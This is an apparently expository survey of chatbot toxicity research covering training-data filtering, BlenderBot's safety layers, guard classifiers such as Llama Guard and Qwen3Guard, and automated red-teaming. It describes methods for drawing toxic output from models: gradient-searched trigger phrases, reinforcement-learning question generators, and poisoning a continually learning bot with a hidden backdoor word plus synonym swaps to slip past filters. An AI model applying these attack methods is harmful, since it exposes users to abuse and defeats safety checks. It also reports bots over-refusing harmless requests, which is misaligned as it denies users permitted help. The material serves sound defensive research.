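One method was to filter the training data. Researchers trained smaller bots, with 400 million parameters, on different versions of the Reddit data and used a classifier to check the bots' replies to Reddit discussions. It flagged 15.9% of the replies from a bot trained on all the data. Removing every example in which a classifier flagged the reply or the preceding conversation left 70% of the data and lowered the rate to 5.8%. Removing everything by authors whose posts were often flagged left only 30% of the data but lowered the rate only to 11.1%. Many people who are usually civil are occasionally offensive, so removing the worst authors still leaves a lot of abuse.

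Neither method made the bots noticeably worse at predicting what people say in friendly conversation. The researchers did not test these bots with people trying to provoke them, but they tested DialoGPT this way, which was also trained on filtered data. With its standard settings, 52.8% of its replies were acceptable, a slightly smaller share than for the unprotected BlenderBot.

Another method was to block offensive words. The chatbot builds several possible replies word by word and keeps the most promising ones, and the researchers made it discard any that contained a word or phrase from a list. This removed the listed words completely, but the share of replies to Reddit discussions that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. The bot could still be offensive using ordinary words. For example, when a user talked about stealing from people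 in a park, the original bot replied that it sounded like a lot of fun.

The researchers also labelled training examples by style, so that they could later ask for a "calm" bot or a "hostile" one. Requesting a calm style reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit discussions from 16.1% to 3.8%. But when people tried to provoke it, the calm bot could still agree with bigoted messages, and 60.0% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% when the researchers requested no style.

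The most successful of these methods, which the researchers called "baked-in" safety, was to train the bot on substituted replies. A classifier checks every training example. If it flags the last message or the human reply to it, the program replaces that reply with an offer to change the subject. The bot learns from these examples when to change the subject, and needs no classifier during the conversation.

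Choosing how many altered examples to use is difficult. With few, the bot almost never changed the subject in Reddit discussions, and a classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. With many, the flagged share fell to 0.9%, but the bot changed the subject 66% of the time. The filtering experiment had removed only about 30% of Reddit examples, so the bot was probably avoiding many harmless discussions. In friendly conversations, it still changed the subject only 0.2% of the time.

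The wording of the substitute reply also mattered. People significantly preferred the original bot to one that had learned to give a bland apology, by 60% to 40%. They had no clear preference between the original and a bot that had learned to suggest new topics.

When people tried to provoke this bot, its two best versions gave acceptable replies 75.6% and 78.3% of the time. The classifiers that had prepared their training data worked better as separate filters, with 87.2% and 83.9% of replies acceptable. This is probably because a filter can check the finished reply, while a bot without one has to detect from the conversation that it is about to say something wrong.

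The ranking changed on an easier test, in which the user's message was a toxic comment from Wikipedia. Bots trained on substituted replies gave acceptable answers 99.4% to 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for bots with separate filters and 67.8% for the original bot. The two kinds of protection differed by only a few replies out of 180, so either would probably be adequate against open abuse, but the separate filter had a clear advantage against subtle provocation.

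### The filter after chatbots learned to decline

Facebook first tried to build more of the protection into the bot. BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, was trained on the provoked conversations and learned to mark its unsafe replies so that a program could replace them. According to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, automatic tools flagged 5% of the bot's replies on an adversarial test, down from 23% for the first BlenderBot. ParlAI's developers still advised using a separate safety layer.

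For BlenderBot 3, a much larger bot with 175 billion parameters, the company went back to relying on a separate classifier. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that their evaluations had found this safer and no less engaging. The classifier had been trained on the conversations in which people provoked a chatbot. The developers also added prepared messages for subjects such as self-harm and Covid, and a list of offensive words.

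The public could try the bot from August 2022. Days after the launch, Meyer's *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022) described it as occasionally antisemitic. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate.

That figure was probably far too low. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate a sample of the replies. The crowdworkers rated 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times as many. The rate was 0.6% in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, which the researchers defined as those where the filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Around 30% of participants had adversarial conversations. Users' complaints were also an unreliable guide to individual replies. Of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate,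 the crowdworkers rated 46% as good.

The filter's F1 was 80.5 on the crowdworkers' provoked conversations and 51.4 on conversations with the public. Real users do differ from crowdworkers, but the comparison exaggerates the drop. The filter was already running during the public conversations, so any offensive reply that users saw was one it had missed. After retraining on conversations with the public, its F1 rose to 98.4 on that kind of data but fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the 2019 adversarial messages.

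The researchers also tested substituted replies again, using a smaller version of the bot. When every substitute was the same sentence, the bot used it far too often, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. Varying the sentence to mention the topic raised the share to 87.7%. They then added counter-examples, which penalised the bot in training for changing the subject in a safe conversation, and the share returned to 90.4%.

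With the counter-examples, 99.6% of the bot's replies in the most hostile conversations counted as safe, up from 59.8%. The classifier that judged the replies had also chosen which training examples to alter, so the increase may partly reflect the bot learning to produce replies which that classifier labels safe.

Even then, Xu and colleagues kept a separate classifier as a second line of defence. Developers can improve a filter without retraining the chatbot, and the filter can catch bad replies that the chatbot's training failed to prevent. This arrangement has lasted into 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, normally runs alongside classifiers, even though the model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

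## 2019 to 2023: programs search for inputs that draw toxic replies

Paying people to provoke a chatbot is slow and expensive, so from 2019 researchers wrote programs to search for provocations. A program can try hundreds of thousands of inputs, which produces too many replies for people to read. Most of these studies relied on a toxicity classifier to identify which attacks had worked, so the classifier's mistakes affected their results.

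### Trigger phrases

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a trigger, a short string of tokens that would make a language model write racist text regardless of what the user wrote after it. They attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Their search builds on HotFlip, which uses gradients to find the most damaging letter to change in a message. Their program replaces whole tokens instead, to make a chosen kind of output more likely. The researchers wrote 30 racist statements as examples of that output. The loss is low when GPT-2 gives such statements a high probability.

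The search starts from a filler, such as "the" repeated six times. For each position, the program estimates how every other token in the vocabulary would change the loss:

estimated change in loss = (new token's vector − current token's vector) · gradient

Suppose the current token's vector is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). Replacing it with a token whose vector is (0.9, 0.3) would change the loss by about 0.7 × (−1) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.8. A token with the vector (0.4, 0.9) would leave the loss unchanged. The program measures the actual loss for the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

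The researchers read 100 of the texts that GPT-2 wrote after the finished trigger, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger included the name of an ethnic group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples, so the rest of the string mattered. The same trigger led to explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large. An attacker could therefore use a trigger found on a model they can inspect to attack a model they can't inspect.

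The trigger was gibberish, however. No ordinary user would type it by accident, and a program could easily detect it as abnormal text.

### Half-sentences from the web

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary text could also lead to toxic output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a language model to continue. About 77,000 of the prompts scored below 0.5 and counted as non-toxic.

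Each of five language models continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective scored the results. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 82% | 44% |

The 48% figure is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky, GPT-2 would reach that figure by producing toxic text only 2.6% of the time, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ = 48%. But some prompts were much riskier than others, and 327 of them drew a continuation scoring at least 0.9 for toxicity from every model, including versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had tried to make safer. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others were innocuous but ended partway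 through a quotation or a stock phrase.

Blocking a list of offensive words only lowered GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

The prompts became a common test for new language models. *GLaM* (2021) used them with Perspective and found that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt. The test transferred poorly to chatbots, which answer a person rather than finish a sentence. When other researchers sent 3,000 of the non-toxic prompts to three chatbots, no chatbot gave toxic replies to more than 0.23% of them.

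### One language model questions another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted questions that an ordinary user might ask. They targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters from Google's DeepMind, and also used Gopher to write the questions.

A language model generates questions, the chatbot answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for offensiveness. The program then uses the questions that drew the most offensive answers to produce the next batch, and repeats the process.

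The researchers first had Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%). The researchers then tried three ways of using these results.

The simplest was to put five earlier questions into the list as examples for Gopher to imitate. The program chose them at random, but favoured those with offensive answers:

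chance of choosing a question ∝ e^(r / 0.1)

Here r is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. Another method fine-tuned Gopher on questions that had drawn offensive answers.

The third method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward for a question was:

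reward = −ln (1 − r)

This gives 0.69 for r = 0.5, 2.30 for r = 0.9 and 4.61 for r = 0.99, so Gopher gains most from questions whose answers the classifier is almost certain are offensive. If that were the only goal, Gopher could learn one successful question and repeat it forever. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the model's original habits:

total loss = α × KL divergence + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

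KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token have changed. Suppose three words originally had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If training shifts them to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.37. A larger α penalizes such shifts more heavily, which keeps the questions varied.

The table's last column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so lower scores mean more variety. The last row gives the results for opening questions from the crowdworkers who had provoked chatbots for Xu and colleagues.

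| Source of the questions | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no examples | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Gopher, with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Gopher, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
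| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, over 40% of answers counted as offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. Gopher was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. That is useful to an attacker, but a developer learns more from a lower success rate spread over many weaknesses. With α = 0.4, the program roughly matched the crowdworkers in both success and variety, and far fewer of its questions were offensive. A much smaller question-writing model, with 7 billion parameters, worked about as well as the large one.

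The bulk results helped the researchers trace some failures to their source. One of the chatbot's offensive jokes, about dyslexic people, appeared 546 times in its training data. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive answers, 37 never appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations, so the program found some problems that people had missed.

Perez and colleagues also used Gopher to try to provoke the chatbot over whole conversations. Offensive replies became more common as the conversations went on, and several in a row made another more likely. The crowdworkers' conversations had shown a similar rise. In the Gopher conversations, no one was learning a particular bot's weaknesses from one message to the next, so the conversation itself probably explains part of the rise.

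### Harmless-looking queries

A filter on users' messages can stop many provocations that are themselves offensive. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues therefore looked for queries that such a filter would let through. They sent comments from 4chan and Reddit to two chatbots, a small BlenderBot and a bot trained on Twitter conversations. They then scored the comments and the bots' replies with Perspective, counting anything that scored at least 0.5 as toxic.

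BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 11% of the toxic comments from 4chan's politics board and about 7% of the harmless ones. Harmless comments still drew more of the toxic replies, because there were far more of them. Harmless comments with toxic replies made up 5.2% of all exchanges, and toxic comments with toxic replies made up 3.2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each bot on the harmless comments that had drawn toxic replies, and had each copy write 3,000 new queries. Harmless queries drew toxic replies in 2.70% of exchanges with BlenderBot and 23.47% with the Twitter bot. (The paper's conclusion gives the second figure as 23.87%, but its table and introduction give 23.47%.) The rate for the Twitter bot was almost nine times what it had been with the original 4chan comments, while the rate for BlenderBot was about half.

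Queries written for the Twitter bot also drew toxic replies from three bots that weren't used in the search, 3.3% to 8.3% of the time. Friendly messages drew them from the same bots at most 0.7% of the time. A safety filter reduced the queries' success rates to between 0.4% and 2.9%.

"Harmless" here means only that the query got a low score from Perspective. Some of the published examples are worded in a way that presupposes a hostile view of Jews, and a person might well have flagged them. The study is good evidence that a keyword-like filter on users' messages is not enough, but weaker evidence that truly innocent questions can draw toxic replies.

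### Fluent triggers and a defence that masks words

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tried to make trigger phrases sound natural. They had one copy of DialoGPT attack another. In the third turn of each conversation, the attacking copy wrote several messages, each built around one trigger word and fitted to the conversation so far. Toxicity classifiers then selected which message to send.

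The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Perplexity was about 10 million for triggers of the 2019 kind, 160 for the new messages and 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation. People also found the new messages more fluent and relevant, and judged that about 20% of the attacks drew a toxic reply. The attack worked best when it sent the most toxic candidate, so the most effective messages sounded natural but were still rude.

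Xu and colleagues' safety layer changes the subject when the bot's reply is toxic, but Mehrabi and colleagues wanted the bot to stay on the subject. Their defence first finds the word in the bot's reply that contributed most to the classifier's decision. It then finds the word in the attacker's message that contributed most to that word, hides it from the bot and asks for a new reply. If the new reply is still toxic, the defence hides another word.

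The defence removed every toxic reply, according to its own classifier, usually after hiding one word. People rated the new replies as more relevant than replies that changed the subject. The researchers also tried to provoke DialoGPT themselves and succeeded 10% of the time. One round of the defence removed 70% of those toxic replies. The defence depends on a particular word causing the toxic reply, so it may not work if the whole message is a subtle insult.

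### Feeding toxic conversations to a bot that keeps learning

Some bots learn from their users after release, as Tay was meant to. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when some of those users are malicious programs. The attacker controls only one side of some conversations and can't edit the training data. But developers typically train the bot to imitate users' messages, so each toxic message becomes an example of how to reply.

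The researchers used other chatbots to simulate ordinary users and generated 24,000 conversations for each of two bots, a version of BlenderBot and a simpler bot they had built from the language model BART. They mixed in conversations with a chatbot trained to be abusive, retrained the bots and counted their toxic replies.

| Poisoned conversations | BART bot, harmless input | BART bot, toxic input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
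|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

Poisoning 1% of conversations made the bots much ruder to rude users, but making them rude to polite users required poisoning far more. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted the poisoning better because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

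An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the bot give toxic replies only when a message contains a chosen word. When 10% of conversations were poisoned, the BART bot gave a toxic reply to 75% of messages with that word and 1.3% of harmless messages without it. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor because nobody would think to try the word.

With 30% of conversations poisoned, filtering out toxic messages before retraining cut the BART bot's rate of toxic replies to toxic input from 60.5% to 5.9%. The attacker then replaced words in the toxic messages with synonyms until a different, publicly available classifier no longer flagged them. Many of these messages also got past the bot's own filter, and the rate rose to 36.7%. Checking the bot's replies as well as its training data limited the rate to 18.2%.

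No real people took part. Poisoning 10% of the conversations on a popular service would require an enormous number of fake ones, so the results are most relevant to small services or to bots that learn separately from each user.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a program collects 10,000 replies from a chatbot and 2% of them are toxic. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones.

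| | Toxic | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 4.5%, more than twice the real one, and 65% of the "successful attacks" drew nothing worse than a clean reply. In general:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The same judge also makes differences in the toxicity rate look smaller than they are. If a better attack doubled the true rate to 4%, the measured rate would rise only from 4.5% to 6.1%. If a defence removed every toxic reply, the measured rate would still be 3%.

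Taking the worst of many attempts greatly increases the effect of a classifier's false positives. RealToxicityPrompts samples 25 continuations per prompt. If a classifier wrongly flagged 3% of clean text and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one continuation for 1 − 0.97²⁵ = 53% of prompts, even if the model never wrote anything toxic. Perspective's error rate on those texts is unknown, and its errors are unlikely to be independent, but Gehman and colleagues found it less reliable on machine-generated text. Its decisions matched their own for 80% of a sample of GPT-2's text, compared with 88% for web pages.

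Si and colleagues compared Perspective's labels for 950 queries and replies with the majority vote of three of the paper's authors. Only 53% of the sentences Perspective flagged were toxic, and it flagged 64% of the toxic ones. These figures and the reported overall agreement of 93% imply that it also flagged roughly 5% of harmless sentences. At that rate, false alarms could account for all of the 2.70% figure for BlenderBot, but not the 23.47% for the Twitter bot. The false alarm rate on replies was probably lower, since Perspective flagged so few replies to friendly messages.

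The choice of toxicity classifier can also change which attack looks best. Si and colleagues tried starting each query with a phrase that had often drawn toxic replies before. On DialoGPT, this raised the success rate from 8.3% to 10.7% when measured by Perspective, but lowered it from 3.7% to 3.3% when measured by a classifier made for dialogue.

Classifier errors can also lower the measured toxicity. Weeks and colleagues set their classifier to avoid false alarms. In a test, 96% of the messages it flagged were toxic, but it caught only 66% of toxic messages, so their bots were probably more toxic than the table shows.

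The judge's errors also affect the search, because the search program learns from the judge's verdicts. In the example above, 65% of the questions selected for the next round would be there by mistake, and reinforcement learning would reward Gopher for finding more like them. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that false positives might be common and advised using a weak classifier only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

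The researchers' own classifier was more likely to flag whoever opened the conversation, because in its training data the crowdworker always spoke first and was more often offensive than the bot. Adding "Hello" before each of Gopher's questions, so that the question was no longer the opening message, cut the share it flagged by a factor of 3.5. The researchers used this correction when they compared questions with answers.

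Defences can also exploit the classifier used to evaluate them. Mehrabi and colleagues applied their defence to GPT-2's continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts. A single round reduced the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to the classifier that the defence used to decide what to hide, but by only 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to Xu and colleagues' safety classifier. An independent classifier gives a fairer result, and a sample of human ratings is better still.

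### Automated red teaming in 2026

By 2026, automated red teaming had spread from rude replies to many other kinds of harm, and large language models had taken over much of the judging. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) tests AI agents that work through other companies' software. One of Anthropic's Haiku models both wrote the attacks and judged them, so it might have counted too many of its own attacks as successful. To check, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the same attempts. In 92% of them, the two models agreed on whether any harm had occurred. Haiku found harm in 92 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 100, so there was no sign that Haiku had overcounted. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with either.

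*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with people and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at deciding whether attacks had worked, and that they substantially overestimated success. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) raises the same concern about automatic vulnerability scanners, whose reported results can depend on the judge as well as the model under test.

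The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models appears safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

As one remedy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends having people check some of the flagged replies and multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In the example of 10,000 replies, this would lower the rate from 4.5% to 1.6%, which is much closer to the true 2% but still too low, because the correction removes the false alarms without adding back the 40 toxic replies that the judge missed. To estimate those, people would also have to read a large sample of the replies that the judge passed, since only about 1 in 240 would be toxic.

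## 2022 to 2026: language models as toxicity classifiers

By 2023, people were asking chatbots to write essays, stories and computer code, and filters built for online comments missed most of the toxic requests. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. Four researchers labelled 7.1% of them toxic, using the OffensEval competition's definition of offensive language.

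| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

The percentages imply that Perspective flagged about 11 prompts in the whole test, 10 of them correctly, and missed more than 350 toxic ones. HateBERT instead flagged too many harmless prompts, and its precision was no better than flagging prompts at random. To save work, the researchers had treated prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them. If anything, this made Perspective look better, because any toxic prompts among them didn't count as misses.

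Requests differ from comments in that the abuse is often in the text the user wants, not in the message itself. "Write a funny speech about why women shouldn't drive" contains no rude words and insults nobody in the conversation. The training data for a comment classifier includes many insults but few requests to write them.

To measure the effect of training data, Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small transformer, on several datasets and tested it on ToxicChat's test prompts. Its F1 was 28.4 after training on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, 47.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, 51.6 on the chatbot abuse in *ConvAbuse* and 72.1 on ToxicChat's own training half. Combining six older datasets gave only 42.7, so adding more data of the wrong kind didn't help. Part of ToxicChat's lead comes from the same four people having labelled both the training and test prompts.

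Giving the classifier the chatbot's reply as well as the user's prompt barely improved its F1 score, which was 72.6 with both and 63.3 with the reply alone. All the prompts came from the start of a conversation, where a request usually makes sense on its own.

Perspective's very low recall was partly due to the threshold. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) measured performance on ToxicChat by the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold. Perspective scored 0.532 and OpenAI's service 0.588, while random scores would give roughly 0.1. Both services therefore ranked the prompts by toxicity fairly well, and a developer could have caught many more toxic ones by choosing a lower threshold.

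### OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI had already found that public data was a poor match for its users' messages. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight separate networks, one for each category. The categories, none of which is called "toxic", are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three.

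The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on messages from OpenAI's users, as the researchers added training data.

| Training data | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.258 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.326 |
| Plus 60,000 examples from users | 0.843 | 0.453 |

Finding enough hateful messages from users was difficult because they made up only 0.17% of randomly chosen messages. At that rate, people would have to label about 588,000 messages to find 1,000 hateful ones. The researchers used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Besides a random sample, they chose messages that the model scored highly and messages with scores near 0.5, where it was least certain. This raised the share of hateful messages to 3.09%, so finding 1,000 of them would take about 32,000 labels.

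Each classifier scored higher on data labelled by its own developer's rules. OpenAI's model scored 0.797 on hate in OpenAI's public test set, compared with 0.691 for Perspective, while Perspective scored 0.977 on Jigsaw's toxic comments, compared with 0.930 for OpenAI's model. OpenAI has since moved to a larger classifier derived from GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation.

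### How a guard model works

A conventional classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so developers have to retrain it to add or change one. A guard model is a language model that receives the definitions as part of its input. Llama Guard, which Meta built from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, takes four things:

- a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
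- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the bot's
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the output is "unsafe", lists the categories that apply. The prompt specifies whether to classify the user's messages or the assistant's responses, so developers can use one model for both sides of a conversation.

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To get a score, the program can compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

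score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

*ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guard models, uses the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question of whether a message breaks a rule. Its formula has two more constants:

score = (P(yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(yes)^(1/T) + P(no)^(1/T) + 2α)

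With T = 1 and α = 0, as in Google's tests, this is the same as the first formula. In the example above, raising T to 2 changes the score from 0.75 to 0.63, and raising α to 0.1 instead changes it to 0.70. Both adjustments move scores towards 0.5, which can help if the model is overconfident.

A guard could still ignore the list of categories and learn one fixed definition of unsafe text. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed random categories from the list during training. In some examples, they removed every category that the message violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", so a hateful message was labeled safe if the list didn't include hate.

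### What the first guards learned from

Llama Guard's data consisted of 13,997 prompts with replies, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. The prompts came from Anthropic's collection of conversations about harmlessness, and Meta's red team labelled them. Criminal planning accounted for 58% of the unsafe prompts, and violence or hate for 26%. None of the six categories covered ordinary insults such as "You're an idiot".

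Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts but 0.626 on ToxicChat, where it still scored higher than Perspective and OpenAI's service. Its results on data labelled by its developers were a poor predictor of its results elsewhere.

Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's in Llama Guard's policy raised its score on OpenAI's test set from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier.

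*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used far more training data, with 86,759 items in 13 categories of risk. Language models wrote much of it, and GPT-4 checked the labels of the generated replies. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat was 70.8, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4. Only 1,888 of the training prompts, about 2%, came from real conversations with chatbots, but leaving them out lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, so the synthetic data did not make up for their absence.

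WildGuard also judges whether a reply is a refusal. A bot may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because it mistakes the question for one about violence. A toxicity score would not reveal this mistake, because the refusal is polite and harmless.

Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, most of them generated by its Gemini model. It chose examples on which an earlier model's predictions were uncertain, avoiding near-duplicates, and three people labelled each one. The versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of 70.4, 69.4 and 72.9 on ToxicChat, so the largest scored only 2.5 points higher than the smallest, with more than 13 times as many parameters. These scores use the threshold that worked best on the test itself, which inflates them slightly.

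ShieldGemma uses a separate question for each of six categories and takes the highest of the six scores as its overall score. This gives it more chances to catch harmful text, but also to raise a false alarm.

### One model, two policies

A guard model's output often differs from a dataset's labels because the labels follow a stricter or more lenient policy. Alibaba's Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", to try to separate these policy differences from real errors (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

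The team had 1.19 million training examples, which larger Qwen models had labelled with the help of a small set of human labels. To find controversial examples, the team split the data in half and trained two models on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged messages more readily than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked messages that the two models labelled differently as controversial. They then repeated the process with the halves swapped.

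A developer can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Aegis is another collection of prompts, with stricter labels than ToxicChat's, and RTP-LX is a set of toxic prompts in many languages.

| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| RTP-LX, English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
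| RTP-LX, Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

Switching modes changes Qwen3Guard's ToxicChat score by 14 points, more than the difference between many competing guards. Its reported average uses whichever mode scored better on each dataset. The other guards' averages involved no such choice, so the comparison favours Qwen3Guard. A developer who doesn't know which mode suits their users can't rely on getting the higher score.

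Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, and its multilingual improvement is easier to trust than the rest because WildGuard scored 93.9 on the English RTP-LX prompts but only 17.3 on the Arabic ones.

### Policies written by the developer

Most of these guards work best with the categories they were trained on. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the developer provides instead of a fixed list of categories. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a gaming forum, which could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating.

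The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a developer can see how it applied a rule and rewrite the rule if necessary. It follows the method of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. The disadvantage is that the model gives a verdict but no calibrated probability (*gpt-oss-safeguard*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation), so a developer has no score to compare with a threshold.

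OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores on ToxicChat of 79.3 for the larger model and 79.9 for the smaller one, both using a short handwritten policy. In a harder internal test, the models had to apply several policies to each message, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of messages, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 for 43.2%. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was 92.6% accurate on each policy would score about 46%.

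Mistral's guard model, Shieldstral, takes a policy in the form of a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and answers with a single token. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes how Mistral trained the model, which has only 3 billion parameters, to follow unfamiliar policies. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a similar one. Mistral then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" to a question about the first rule and "no" to one about the second. In an experiment on categories that differed from those in training, adding such examples to the public data raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4.

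The finished Shieldstral model scored 91.3 on a similar test. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has about seven times as many parameters as Shieldstral, scored 94.1. Both models averaged an F1 of 84.9 on ordinary safety tests. Mistral made the test of new policies in much the same way as Shieldstral's training data, though with different language models, and this similarity may have helped Shieldstral's score.

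### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

Most guards classify a reply only once it is complete, when the user may already have read it. A streaming guard checks each token as the chatbot produces it. The Qwen team made one by adding a small classifier that labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and reported that it was modestly less accurate than the non-streaming version.

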